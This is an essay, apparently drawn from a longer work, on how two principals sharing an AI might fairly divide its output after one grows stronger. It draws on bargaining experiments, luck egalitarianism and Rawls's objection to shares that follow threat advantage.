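Experiments can show how far people act on ideas of desert when money is at stake, and which terms they are likely to resist, but they can't settle whether A deserves more. People can be wrong about what someone deserves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a man whose whole community admires him for bombing a school still doesn't deserve admiration. The participants in these studies were also students and members of the public dealing with small sums, so applying the results to states takes some caution.

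People make less use of a strong fallback than bargaining theory predicts. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had pairs of people divide a sum of money and randomly set their fallbacks each round at 5% to 45% of the sum. In one version, both people made a single demand at the same time and received only their fallbacks if the combined demands exceeded the sum. In the other, they could exchange offers freely until time ran out.

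Each extra unit of fallback brought people about 0.2 more units from the bargain in the first version and 0.3 in the second, instead of the predicted 0.5. At those rates, A's growth would bring it 6 to 9 units instead of 15. Anbarci and Feltovich found that risk aversion could not explain this weak response, but a simple model in which people also care about the other person's payoff could.

Earning their fallbacks had no clear effect on how much bargainers held back in a later experiment, reported in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017). The 176 participants first spent five minutes converting strings of letters into numbers, and each correct string added 15 pence to their fallback. They then bargained over £10. When neither person's fallback exceeded half the total, participants responded to the two fallbacks about 25% as much as theory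 predicts in the single-demand version and 68% as much with free bargaining. With random fallbacks, the figures had been about 40% and 60%.

A fallback above half the total had a much larger effect. An equal split would then leave the stronger person worse off than no deal. The response rose to 72% of the prediction in the single-demand version and 87% with free bargaining, and equal splits fell from roughly half of all agreements to between 5% and 8%. A's fallback of 50 is at this boundary. A might get little from its growth with a fallback of 50 and considerably more with one of 55, even if it had worked no harder for the last 5 units than for the others.

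The two experiments differed in other ways, and the second also involved some hidden luck, because the researchers gave some participants shorter strings than others. In *Is earned bargaining power more fully exploited?* (2019), Feltovich compared earned and random fallbacks directly. One group earned their fallbacks through a task, another did the task but received random fallbacks, and a third received random fallbacks with no task. People responded more to their bargaining position when they had earned it. Anbarci and Feltovich, discussing an early version of this study, call the increase small but significant.

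Permission to use an advantage may matter more than having earned it. In a 1985 experiment that Anbarci and Feltovich also discuss, Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer had some people earn the better position by winning a game of skill. Winning made little difference by itself. To exploit their position, people also needed instructions saying that this was acceptable, and these instructions mattered more than the game. If A and B resemble these participants, a sentence in their first agreement about what each may do with its growth could affect the outcome more than how A achieved that growth.

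With more than two principals, the voting rule also matters. In theoretical work described by the University of Nottingham, researchers found that a better fallback always helps a party when a deal needs everyone's consent. Under majority rule it can hurt, because the others would rather form a majority with someone who will accept less. A principal that had worked hard to become strong might then be left out of the deal.

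In all these experiments, the stronger person's advantage was a better fallback. Karagözoğlu and Riedl (2010), in *Information, uncertainty, and subjective entitlements in bargaining*, studied people who had contributed to a joint product and had equal fallbacks of zero. They paired 348 people and gave everyone a 16-question quiz. In half of the conditions, the pair's total score determined how much money they had to divide. In the other half, there was only a 25% chance that the score determined the amount, and otherwise the amount was random. Some pairs learned which member had done better. Everyone then said what division a neutral arbitrator would consider fair, and each pair had ten minutes to agree or get nothing from the bargaining.

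When pairs knew who had done better, the better performers thought a fair share for themselves was 61% of the money, while the worse performers thought the better performers should get 53%. They settled on an average of 55%, only about 5 percentage points above an equal split. Pairs that didn't know agreed on an average of 51%, and most split the money equally. Knowing also lengthened the talks, from an average of 255 seconds to 424.

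If A's work had increased what the partners produce together, A could therefore expect some reward, though probably less than it thought fair. Publishing an exact account of who contributed what might also prolong the dispute, since each side would tend to interpret it in its own favor.

### Effort, circumstances and the use of AI

Bargaining results reflect both people's ideas of fairness and their fear of ending up without a deal. Experiments in which people with nothing to gain judge or pay others come closer to measuring their ideas of fairness alone.

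Some of these suggest that success with an AI may count for less than other success. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) first had people count emojis in five pictures for a bonus of £1. Some could press a button to see a language model's answer. In the second stage, 491 people in the UK decided whether to spend their own money to reduce the bonuses of people who had answered everything correctly. Each penny spent destroyed five pence. The more a person had used the model, the more of their bonus was destroyed, with an average loss of 36% for those who had used it for all five pictures. People who said they had not used the model, without proof, lost more than people who verifiably had not.

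Niszczota and Grützner connect this to the belief that rewards should match effort. In their task, pressing a button replaced the effort, whereas A's retraining added effort and made the AI more useful. A might therefore keep more sympathy, if observers can see that work. If they see only that A used the AI heavily and became richer, they may assume that the AI did most of the work.

Heavy use may also count against A's claim to competence. In an experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers rated 20 others from profiles showing how accurate each had been in an earlier job and how much each had relied on AI. The raters earned more if their scores matched the others' accuracy in a second job, but they still marked people down for relying on AI. They may have thought heavy users were less able rather than less deserving.

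Effort also depends on circumstances. Because retraining paid off more in A's industries, A had more reason to work hard. Andre (2023), in *Shallow Meritocracy*, tested whether people take such differences into account. He hired workers to find email addresses and assigned them at random to earn 50 cents or 10 cents for each one. Those who knew they would earn 50 cents completed 16.8 tasks on average, and those who knew they would earn 10 cents completed 5.0.

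A sample of 653 people from the US public then decided how to divide the earnings of pairs of workers, one on each rate. For half of these judges, the workers had not known their rates until they finished, so the rates could not have affected their effort. For the other half, the workers had known from the start, and the low rate had discouraged one of them. The judges compensated for the unequal rates by raising the low-rate worker's share from about 32% to 44%, but they gave no extra compensation for discouragement. The low-rate worker received 44.1% when the workers learned their rates afterwards and 43.6% when they knew them from the start.

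The judges knew that pay affects effort, and even slightly overestimated how much. Reminding them of this just before they decided had no effect, but they gave a low-rate worker more when they had reliable information that he would have worked harder at the high rate. Even then, they disagreed about the principle. Andre estimated that 28% wanted to reward the effort each worker would have made in equal circumstances, 40% wanted to reward actual effort, 16% accepted whatever inequality they found, and 15% favored equal pay in every case.

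If the 28% are right, the 12 units overstate what A deserves. B might have worked as hard as A if its industries had suited the AI as well, so part of the gain that the example attributes to effort would be due to fit. If the 40% are right, B made its choice and has no complaint. The survey doesn't show which group is right, but it suggests that B will persuade few people just by saying that it had less reason to try. B would need evidence that it would have worked as hard in A's position. The best evidence might come from those of B's industries that did suit the AI, if firms there worked as hard as A's.

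## Separating choice from luck in a principal's gains

If B did find that evidence, it could complain that it was the weaker partner because of luck in which industries it had when the AI arrived, not because its people tried less. Some philosophers think such complaints are sound. Anderson named them luck egalitarians in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), which attacks their views. According to *Luck egalitarianism* (Brouwer and Kloeg, 2025), the view's central claim is that an inequality is unjust if the people who have less did not bring it on themselves.

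The idea grew out of a dispute over Rawls, who had argued that inequalities should benefit the worst off. Critics objected that this ignores how people came to be worst off. Knight (2012), in *Distributive Luck*, repeats an example in which a productive gardener has to subsidize an equally gifted neighbor who plays tennis all day. Ronald Dworkin answered the objection in 1981 with a theory that corrects inequalities caused by people's circumstances but not those caused by their choices. Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen published their own versions in 1989.

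Dworkin, Arneson and Cohen disagree about what to equalize. According to Knight's *Luck Egalitarianism* (2013), Dworkin chose resources, Arneson chose opportunities to get what one prefers, and Cohen thought both mattered. If B were content with very little, Arneson would find less to correct than Dworkin or Cohen would.

### Brute luck and option luck

Dworkin distinguished option luck from brute luck. Option luck is how a deliberate gamble turns out, when the gambler should have foreseen the risk and could have declined it, as when someone buys shares and they rise in value. Brute luck is how all other risks turn out, such as the risk of being hit by a meteorite. Most luck egalitarians would correct only the effects of brute luck.

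Of the 30 units A added to its fallback, the 12 from effort came from choice and the 6 from the gamble look like option luck. The 6 from fit are brute luck, because A did nothing to make its industries suit the AI. The 6 units of growth unrelated to the AI are harder to classify. Luck egalitarians care whether a gain reflects a choice, not whether it came through the AI, so these units would count if A had saved and invested to produce them, but not if it had struck oil.

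An arbitrator who counted only the effort and the gamble would use a baseline of (38, 20) and award A 59 of the 100 units. If she also counted the unconnected growth, the baseline would be (44, 20) and A would get 62. A would get 65 if every unit counted, so its brute luck adds only 3 units a year to its award. On these classifications, luck egalitarianism leaves A with most of its advantage.

### Whether B could have taken the gamble

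B lost nothing on the risky venture, but it now faces a partner that won. A answers that B had the same chance and turned it down. That answer fails if B heard about the venture too late, or if a loss that A could easily have absorbed would have ruined B.

Luck egalitarians often impose a similar condition to protect people who take risks and lose. *Risk, Responsibility, and Choice* (Hyams 2019) discusses a case from Eyal's *Egalitarian Justice and Innocent Choice*. A woman lives in a county where earthquakes are rare and doesn't make a costly move to one where they are even rarer. If an earthquake destroys her home, it seems wrong to deny her help on the ground that she chose the risk. Many luck egalitarians therefore think people should bear the results of their choices only if their options were reasonable.

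Hyams argues that the most plausible justifications for this condition fail. One is that people aren't responsible for what they could not reasonably have avoided, but a person can be responsible for a choice even if all the alternatives were poor. The condition that B must have had a fair chance at the gamble has firmer support. Arneson requires that people start with equivalent sets of options. If B's offer was worse than A's through no choice of B's, the difference between the offers is itself brute luck.

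Suppose the venture tied up staff worth 2 units a year and paid 8 if it succeeded, for a net gain of 6 units from success and a net loss of 2 from failure. If A had a one-half chance of success, the gamble was worth 2 units a year to A on average. If B had only a one-quarter chance, because the venture suited A's industries better, the gamble was worth nothing to B on average. If A succeeded, 2 of its 6 units would then reflect a better offer, and only the other 4 would be option luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* gives a similar mixed case, in which a farmer must choose between a 75% risk of losing the crop to cold and a 70% risk of losing it to flooding. If the crop fails, the loss is mostly brute luck, since the farmer could do little about the odds.

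B would still have risked falling behind A even with an equally good offer. Andrew Williams argues, in an exchange with Otsuka in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, that someone who refuses to gamble can avoid becoming worse off than before, but not worse off than a gambler who wins. A can therefore say that B had an equal chance of getting ahead, but not that B could have stayed level with A by being careful.

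Cohen doubted that an equal chance is enough to make the result fair. He imagined two people, alike in every relevant way, who each have $100,000 and bet half of it on a coin toss. One ends up with $150,000 and the other with $50,000. Cohen thought the loser had no right to complain, because he had agreed to the bet, but that the result was still unfair. In *Option luck, gambling, and fairness*, Butt (2012) argues that this doesn't show every gamble is unfair, because the example rules out any morally relevant difference between the parties. He thinks an inequality can be fair if it results from such a difference. A could argue that its willingness to take a risk is a morally relevant difference. But A can't rely on the loser's consent, as Cohen's winner can, because B never agreed to a bet with A.

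A useful check is what would have happened if the venture had failed. With nothing else changed, A's fallback would have dropped from 20 to 18 and its share of the 100 from 50 to 49. If A would have accepted that cut, it has a reasonable case for counting the win. If it would have asked B to help cover the loss, or if a failure could have damaged the shared AI, part of what A risked was B's.

### How much should depend on a choice

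Even when someone chooses freely among fair options, we still need a rule for what should follow from the choice. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti calls this rule a principle of stakes, which Elford describes as specifying the costs and gains people should be held responsible for as a result of their choices. Brouwer and Kloeg illustrate the need for such a principle with Agnes, who is injured while rescuing a neighbor from a burning house. She chose the risk, but it doesn't follow that she should pay all her medical bills.

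One possible principle, contextualism, is that people should bear whatever consequences their choices happen to have. If Agnes has no insurance, she pays. Other luck egalitarians think she should bear only the consequences she deserves, or only those that it would be best for society for her to bear. Under either of these principles, Agnes probably would not have to pay.

For A, contextualism means that the 18 units from effort and the gamble are worth whatever they bring in the bargain, which is 9 units a year under the standard formula. But A and B are now negotiating the context, including the rule about who keeps a copy of the AI. Under a different rule, the same effort and gamble would have given A a smaller advantage, so A can't defend a rule by pointing to the consequences A's choices would have under it.

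The alternatives could give A much less. A might keep everything it made for itself over the past five years and still have no claim to more than half of the joint output. Knight would also limit A's credit for the gamble, because he thinks it is arbitrary for people who take identical gambles to end up with different amounts. One way to do this would be to credit A with the gamble's average result of 2 units instead of the 6 it won, which would make its share 57 instead of 59.

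B's choices need the same scrutiny. Suppose B declined the venture because its engineers were busy maintaining the shared AI, which A also depended on. B is then in a position like Agnes's, and it seems unfair for its share to shrink. Eyal holds that disadvantages people freely risk can still be unjust, and B's smaller share looks like a good example.

Distinguishing choice from luck does not determine which of these principles to use. Two arbitrators could agree on the source of every unit and still disagree by 9 units a year about A's share.

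### Insurance against being left behind

Dworkin had a method for deciding how much the lucky owe the unlucky. He imagined shipwreck survivors who bid for an island's resources with equal numbers of clamshells, until nobody prefers anyone else's bundle to their own. An auction can't equalize health or talent, so he added an imaginary insurance market:

1. Everyone has the same wealth and knows how common each misfortune is, but not whether it will happen to them.
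2. Each person decides how much cover to buy, at a price that reflects the odds and the size of the payout.
3. The government estimates how much cover people would typically have bought.
4. It collects the premiums as taxes and pays the benefits to people who suffer the misfortune.

When people differ in talent, the misfortune they insure against is earning too little. According to First Things' review of Dworkin's *Sovereign Virtue*, higher earners in this market pay a larger percentage of their income, and most people insure only a modest income. The review explains that Dworkin turned to insurance because nobody can tell how much of a person's income comes from talent and how much from ambition. An arbitrator likewise can't tell how much of A's gains come from effort and how much from fit.

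At the start, A and B know that one of them will have a fallback of 50 and the other a fallback of 20, and that each has an equal chance of being the stronger. Without insurance, the stronger party would end up with 65 and the weaker with 35. Under full cover, the stronger would pay the weaker 15 units a year, leaving both with 50. Half cover would leave them with 57.5 and 42.5.

Insurance doesn't reduce either party's average share, because every unit one party gives up goes to the other. If each extra unit matters less to a party the more it already has, both would want full insurance. For example, if each values its share at the square root of the number of units, an even chance of 65 or 35 units is worth only as much as a certain 48.8. The average is 50, so each would give up a little over 1 unit a year to avoid the risk.

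This suggests that A and B would buy more cover than Dworkin's citizens, but they would have some reason not to buy full cover. Full cover would protect each of them against its own idleness as well as its bad luck, since a party that never learned to use the AI would get the same share as one that did. They might prefer to insure only the fit, which is worth 3 units a year in the bargain. If they couldn't separate fit from effort, partial cover for the whole gap would be a sensible compromise.

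The policy would also be hard to enforce. Dworkin's premiums are taxes, but if A and B are states, no government above them can collect those taxes. If A's fallback rose above 50, A would do better to leave than to pay for full cover.

Parties can also sign such a policy before they know who will pull ahead, and it then binds them because they agreed to it. Dworkin's policy is only hypothetical, and insurance that nobody chose to buy probably can't turn brute luck into option luck, an objection raised in course notes from Pomona College. The imaginary market is better understood as an estimate of how a fair arrangement would treat people who faced the same risk and had no chance to insure. B's claim would rest on the fairness of that arrangement, not on any promise from A.

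Williams and Otsuka disagree about whether fair insurance is enough. Otsuka argues that if full cover was unavailable or unreasonably expensive, people who go blind with only partial cover are still worse off through no choice of their own. Williams defends Dworkin's view that people should be equally placed when they face a risk but need not be afterward. Vallentyne (2002), in *Brute Luck, Option Luck, and Equality of Initial Opportunities*, also argues that justice does not always require equalizing brute luck, and focuses on people's prospects at the start. On his view, A's 6 units from fit may not be unjust if the AI was equally likely to suit either party. A standard objection is that a caste society would be unjust even if it assigned babies to castes by a fair lottery.

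Otsuka's objection is most serious when applied to the parties' say over the AI. A can replace the units that B loses, but perhaps no number of units would compensate B for losing its veto over what the AI does. Parties who foresaw this would probably insure their say directly, by agreeing that every change to the AI's aims would need joint consent.

### When effort depends on luck

The figures of 12 units for effort and 6 for fit depend on the two being separate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes why they may not be. In its example, Adam has little talent and makes little effort, while Beatrice has a lot of talent and works hard. If their talents had been reversed, their levels of effort would have been too. Adam can fairly ask why Beatrice's effort should earn her more, when he would have worked just as hard with her talent.

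B could say the same if it would have retrained its workforce with A's industries and A would not have done so with B's. One response is to reward the average effort each party would have made across both sets of circumstances. A and B would then be equal, and the 12 units would drop out of the baseline. But a third partner that would have worked hard in any industry would now earn more than A for the same actual work, because of work it would have done in a situation that never arose.

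The difficulty can extend to every choice, because each has causes that the chooser did not control. If whatever results from luck is itself luck, all 30 of A's units are luck and it should get 50. Dworkin avoided this by relying on the distinction people draw between choice and circumstance in their own lives. Arneson and Cohen deferred to whichever theory of free will and responsibility turns out to be best. Knight sides with them, arguing that it is arbitrary to make someone bear the consequences of a choice for which we know they weren't really responsible.

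Knight may be right in principle, but an arbitrator has to decide before philosophers settle the question of free will. If the comparison of similar firms suggested that half of A's extra effort came from its better incentives, she could for now count 6 of the 12 units and treat the other 6 as brute luck.

Susan Hurley raised a different objection, that removing the effects of luck does not by itself produce equality. She imagined two people stranded on separate islands, one fertile and one barren. If a stranger delivers enough fertilizer to make the islands equally fertile, neither person controlled the result, so the equality is as much a matter of luck as the inequality was. Luck egalitarians reply that they start from equality for other reasons and use luck only to decide which departures from it are acceptable.

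The reply works for A and B because they did not differ in any relevant way when they first agreed to split the 100 units equally. If A had paid for three quarters of the AI, luck egalitarians would need a separate argument for starting from an equal split.

### The relational critique

Anderson thinks it is a mistake to focus on where an advantage came from. She is a relational egalitarian, who holds that egalitarians should aim to end oppression and create a community in which people stand as equals, not to remove the effects of brute luck. One of her objections to luck egalitarianism is that it abandons people who choose badly. In her example, an uninsured driver causes an accident, and the emergency workers leave him to die by the road. B's case would be similar if it had done little with the AI and could no longer afford to run its hospitals. Many luck egalitarians would respond by guaranteeing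 everyone a minimum, whatever they had chosen.

Anderson also objects that judging how responsible people are for their situation is intrusive and demeaning. To classify A's gains, the arbitrator would need to see the accounts of A's companies and perhaps some state secrets, which A might reasonably refuse to share. B would have to prove that it had used the AI badly through no fault of its own, and it might reasonably refuse too.

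If Anderson is right, what A's strength allows it to do to B matters more than how A acquired it. A split of 65 and 35 could be acceptable if B still had an equal say and enough to live on, while an equal split could be unacceptable if A alone controlled the AI. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Is Good Luck Unfair?*, Samuel Scheffler similarly thinks that equality is opposed to oppression and the undemocratic distribution of power, not to luck. Strength that A gained through honest work could threaten B as much as strength it gained by accident.

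This is a good reason to protect B's say regardless of the source of A's gain, but it gives little guidance on dividing the benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between helping the worse off and helping the best off in a society where everyone can already function as an equal. Anderson's theory seems to treat the two options as equally good, which many people find hard to accept. Under her theory, it would also not matter whether B got 35 units or 50 once B was secure, so the arbitrator would need another principle to choose.

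### When the principals are states or companies

Luck egalitarians mostly write about individuals. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls argued against extending a similar kind of equality to whole societies. He imagined two societies with the same wealth and population. One decides to industrialize and save more, while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral way of life. Some decades later, the first is twice as rich. Rawls thought it unacceptable to tax the richer society to benefit the poorer one, provided both were free and responsible for their own decisions.

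A could compare its retraining to the decision to industrialize in Rawls's example of two societies. The comparison supports A's claim to the 12 units from effort, but not to the 6 from fit, because Rawls's societies start out equal and differ only in what they choose. Rawls would probably not have corrected for fit either, since he opposed continuing transfers between societies once each could support decent institutions, but leaving fit uncorrected needs an argument beyond this example.

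A common reply to Rawls is that the citizens of the pastoral society did not individually choose to be poorer. Some voted for industry and lost, and others were not yet born. For them, the decision was a circumstance they had to live with. B's failure to retrain might likewise be brute luck for most people in B.

Lippert-Rasmussen (2007), in *My Choice, Our Choice*, shows why this reply may not be enough. In the paper's example, Charles will have 100 units whatever happens. Adam and Betty will each have 100 if they cooperate in growing crops and 95 if they both work alone. If only one of them cooperates, that person gets 90 and the other gets 110. They both work alone and end up slightly poorer than Charles. Neither could have done better by acting differently, given what the other did, but they would have matched Charles if both had cooperated. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that luck egalitarians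 need not object to this inequality, because Adam and Betty's choices together produced it.

The same could be true of B's adult citizens, who could have retrained the country together, though not alone. This argument is strongest if B is a democracy whose voters debated the retraining and rejected it. It is much weaker if a dictator made the decision, and it does not apply to children. A's effort therefore gives it a better claim against B now than it will have in 30 years, when many of B's citizens will have had no part in the decision.

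Companies fit the theory somewhat better. Shareholders usually choose to invest and can sell their shares, so a loss they suffer from a management decision is closer to option luck than a loss citizens suffer from a government's mistake. Employees have less control, and changing jobs may be hard.

If individual people are what matters, the original equal split also needs a defense. If B had ten times A's population, 50 units each would give A's people ten times as much per person. If A's people were much poorer than B's in other respects, A's 6 lucky units might make the world more equal. The arbitrator would have to compare the lives of two populations. That is far more than A and B asked her to do when they reopened an agreement about one AI.

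## Rawls's objection to shares that follow threat advantage

If a better fallback, however A got it, were the wrong kind of reason for a larger share, the arbitrator would not need to sort A's gain into effort and luck. John Rawls held roughly that view. He first defended it in 1958, in reply to a lecture about two musicians, and was still defending it in a 2001 book.

### The trumpeter and the pianist

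The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, imagined two musicians in adjoining flats. Matthew plays jazz on the trumpet, Luke plays classical piano, and each would rather play without the other's noise. Braithwaite wanted to show that moral philosophers could give practical advice in such disputes, and he used game theory to work out how an arbitrator should divide the evenings.

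On any evening, both men can play at once, one can play alone, or neither can play. If they reach no agreement and both play, Matthew likes the result more than silence, while Luke likes it less. Luke could avoid this by not playing, but then Matthew would play alone. Matthew therefore has the threat advantage.

Braithwaite first works out how far ahead one man would be if each tried to get the better of the other. He then chooses the division of evenings that benefits both men as much as possible while preserving that lead. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) reports that this gives Matthew 26 evenings to Luke's 17. The calculation also needs a common scale for the two men's preferences. Braithwaite's argument for his scale was mostly geometrical and might not have persuaded Luke.

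Rawls replied by changing the instruments in Braithwaite's example. Suppose Matthew is a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. On Braithwaite's analysis, it is then fair for Matthew to play whenever he likes. Rawls thought the analysis had clearly gone wrong. He accepted game theory as mathematics and as an account of how amoral egoists might behave, but he denied that it could explain fairness if it took the parties' preferences and relative positions as given.

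Rawls later described the missing element as a morally acceptable status quo. In the terms used for A and B, Braithwaite had a bargaining rule but no defensible baseline. Rawls also cited the economist Amartya Sen's argument that Nash's solution has a similar ethical defect.

### Why threat advantage is not a conception of justice

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls objects that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. Several arguments support this objection, some more strongly than others.

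One of Rawls's objections concerns the purpose of principles of justice. People make conflicting claims on what they produce together, and a principle must put those claims in order. Rawls considers whether trial by combat would qualify, since some claims do win. He answers that people accept principles of justice to avoid settling matters by force and cunning. The order must therefore rest on relevant facts about the parties that are independent of their social position and their capacity to intimidate. The standard bargaining formula does not meet this condition. Under it, A gets 15 extra units because A would do better in a breakdown, and B would have gotten them if B's fallback had risen instead, even if both had kept doing the same joint work.

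This argument is logically weak. The formula gives one definite answer for every pair of fallbacks, so it puts the claims in order. The formula fails only if the order has to rest on morally relevant facts, and A and B disagree about whether a fallback is such a fact. Rawls himself says that only the reasonableness of the whole theory, not definitions, can justify a condition of this kind.

Rawls's argument from accident is better. When Matthew becomes a drummer who doesn't mind the violin, Luke's interest in having evenings to himself is as strong as before, but his share falls from 17 evenings in 43 to whatever Matthew leaves him. A's 6 units from fit are an accident of this sort, but the 12 units from effort are not, unless one accepts Rawls's view that even the willingness to work hard depends on fortunate circumstances. B can argue that the effort is irrelevant, because the formula rewards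 only the better fallback that the effort produced.

Matthew's trumpet makes Luke's evening worse than silence, while A threatens only to leave, which would give B the same 20 units it could always have had. A could therefore object that it hasn't intimidated anyone, but an example in Luban's *Bargaining and Compromise* (1985) suggests that this is not a complete defense. Rich and Poor will receive $1,000 if they can agree on how to divide it. Rich offers Poor $100 and threatens to walk away. Rich can afford to lose the money and Poor can't, so Poor accepts. Poor is $100 better off, but Luban expects most people to find the outcome outrageous, because Rich got it by economic bullying.

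He also shows how much the verdict depends on the standard used. The deal might satisfy both equally if $100 means as much to Poor as $900 does to Rich, whereas a principle of need might give Poor $950. A's conduct is milder than Rich's, since A has a real alternative worth 50 and would leave B with 35 of 100 units, while Rich leaves Poor with a tenth. But the two cases have the same structure, so A still needs some reason for a larger share besides its ability to walk away.

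Rawls's strongest argument concerns what the parties could accept from one another. In his 1958 article, he describes people who already share a set of institutions and meet from time to time to hear complaints about them, so the procedure is more like renegotiating institutions than founding them. Before hearing any complaint, they must agree on the principles for judging all of them, and those principles will bind them on future occasions they can't foresee. Each is therefore wary of proposing a rule that happens to suit its present position. Rawls compares the resulting restrictions to those a person would keep in mind when designing a practice in which his enemy would assign him his place.

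If A proposes that shares should follow fallbacks, it must accept that rule in every later round, even if B becomes the stronger party. A might accept this if it expects to stay stronger, but that expectation depends on knowing its own circumstances, and Rawls's procedure is supposed to stop parties from fitting principles to such knowledge.

### Advantages that build up over time

Rawls returned to the subject in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001). He argued there that people can settle fair terms as equals only if nobody can use the edge in bargaining that social and historical trends gradually give to some of them. He thought that such advantages "inevitably arise" in every society (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). On this view, shares should not follow a person's political power, wealth or native endowments.

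If such advantages are inevitable, they will appear even after a perfectly fair start. A and B could have signed fair terms in the first year and still need to correct for advantages gained over the next five. The feedback calculation, in which A's share climbs from 65 toward 80 over successive rounds, illustrates this accumulation. On Rawls's view, the parties should remove the advantage before they settle new terms, because otherwise the inequality in each agreement carries over into the next.

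Rawls removes threat advantage with a thought experiment, the original position, in which imaginary parties choose principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about economics, politics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, aims or attitude to risk, or even how rich their society is. Rawls concludes that they have "no basis for bargaining in the usual sense". A party could threaten to hold out for principles that favored it, but it would not know which ones those were. Since nothing distinguishes the parties, the same arguments convince them all, and one person chosen at random could do the reasoning for everyone.

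The arbitrator can therefore apply the veil of ignorance without assembling anyone, by asking which rule A and B would choose if each knew that one partner would outgrow the other but not which one. Rawls also requires the answer to be the same whenever someone takes up this point of view. A rule that passes in the first year must also pass in the fifth, and A's growth in between is not a reason to choose another.

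The veil does not automatically produce an equal split, but the parties would choose one over the standard formula if the total were 100 either way. The formula leaves the weaker party with 35, and each party might turn out to be the weaker one, without knowing how likely that is.

But under the formula, the prospect of better terms might make both partners work harder on the joint project. With fallbacks of 50 and 20, the weaker party gets half the total minus 15, which is more than 50 once the total passes 130. If the total reached 140, the weaker party would get 55 and the stronger 85, so both would do better than under an equal split of 100. The veil therefore rules out A's strength as a reason in itself, but it allows a rule that rewards strength because the weaker party benefits. A can't make that argument on the figures in the example, since its growth left the joint total at 100.

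### Terms that survive a change in power

An agreement may also break down when one party becomes dominant. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, describes a treaty between two states with opposed aims. Prudent negotiators draft it so that both states know neither would gain by violating it. Each then complies out of national interest, which includes its reputation for honoring treaties, but is ready to pursue its own goals at the other's expense if conditions change. Rawls calls this a modus vivendi.

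His historical example is religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy. They could accept toleration while neither was able to win, but whichever side became dominant would have abandoned it.

In an overlapping consensus, by contrast, people with different religions and philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. To tell the two apart, Rawls asks whether the parties would keep supporting the principles if their own side grew and eventually became dominant. He drew the same contrast in *Political Liberalism* (1993).

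A faces that test in the fifth year. When both fallbacks were 20, self-interest alone could explain why A accepted an equal split. Now the same split gives A nothing beyond its fallback. If A abandons the principle of equal division, it probably supported the principle in the first year only out of self-interest.

A has one good answer to this charge. It may always have believed that shares should follow strength, and it might have accepted 35 units without complaint if B had grown instead. A's principle would then have stayed the same while its share changed. But Rawls remarked in 1958 that a man whose moral judgments always coincide with his interests may be suspected of having no morality at all. B could reasonably ask for evidence, such as a statement that A made before either of them knew which would grow.

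Rawls may underrate prudence, though. A party that expects to be weak again has a selfish reason not to set a precedent that shares follow strength. Institutions can also make leaving expensive. Suppose A could get 55 alone but would lose 10 of it in broken contracts and duplicated staff. Its fallback is then 45, so it will keep an equal split of 50 without any moral commitment. Terms that rest on exit costs can survive a considerable change in power, but A would gain by leaving once it could get more than 60 before those costs.

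### Whether the objection applies to a contract

Rawls was mainly writing about the basic structure of a society, meaning its main political, social and economic institutions and how they fit together. This is a larger subject than an agreement over one AI. In the 1987 article, he says he framed his conception of justice at first only for this structure. One could then try to extend it to relations between states, and would also need to work out how it applies to associations within a state.

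The reason for the restriction is that people are born into a society and usually spend their lives in it, so they can't decline its terms as a company can decline a contract. Companies with better outside offers routinely use them in negotiations, and few people regard every resulting price as unjust. If A and B are companies in a reasonably just country, taxes and competition law can deal with much of the inequality their bargain leaves. In that case, Rawls's objection gives B little direct support.

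States are a harder case because no government above them can make the corrections. The 1958 article covers them, since it uses "person" to refer to nations, provinces, business firms, churches or teams as well as human beings. The principles of justice apply to them all, although individual human beings have a certain logical priority. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls also put the representatives of whole peoples behind a veil that hides their relative strength, so he evidently thought that strength should not shape the basic rules between peoples. But those rules cover matters such as keeping treaties, and Rawls opposed continuing transfers between societies, so the rules don't give B a claim to half of the 100 units.

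The objection is probably stronger the more the shared AI resembles a basic structure. If the AI schedules factories, and either state could buy a similar service elsewhere, the agreement is close to an ordinary contract. If it does most of the useful work in both countries, and people born there can't escape its decisions, the agreement's terms affect their lives much as a constitution or a property system does. B would then have good reason to object to terms set by A's bargaining strength.

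### The original split or equality

If the arbitrator accepts the objection and removes A's bargaining advantage, she could either return to the division the parties first agreed on or start from equality. In the example, both options give the same result because A and B began with equal fallbacks and an equal split. The results would differ if A had already been stronger when the two first met.

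If A's original fallback is 40 and B's is 20, the standard formula first gives A 60 and B 40. When A's fallback rises to 50, the split becomes 65 and 35. An equal split would remove both the 5 units A gained from its recent growth and the 10 that came from its earlier advantage, while returning to the original terms would remove only the 5.

According to Otsuka, *Political Liberalism* measures mutual advantage from equal division, not from each person's present or expected situation. Rawls had in mind a society where property is very unequal, largely because of fortune and luck, and where gains measured from the status quo would build on that inequality. On this view, the first split between A and B deserves no special protection, since it may reflect an older threat advantage. This is a problem for B if its lawyers argue that the original terms were fair because both sides signed them. Setting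 the first split aside may also be unfair to A if the 60 units were a return on having paid for more of the AI, so the arbitrator would have to find out what the split was for.

Equality is only a starting point for Rawls, because some inequalities leave everyone better off. Fisher and McClennen (2011), in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited*, set out this reasoning in two stages. First, the initial distribution should be equal because differences in talent and endowment are morally arbitrary. Second, rational parties should move to an unequal arrangement if it would make everyone better off. Among the arrangements in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off, they should choose the most equal. This corresponds to Rawls's difference principle, under which inequalities of income and wealth must benefit the least advantaged as much as possible.

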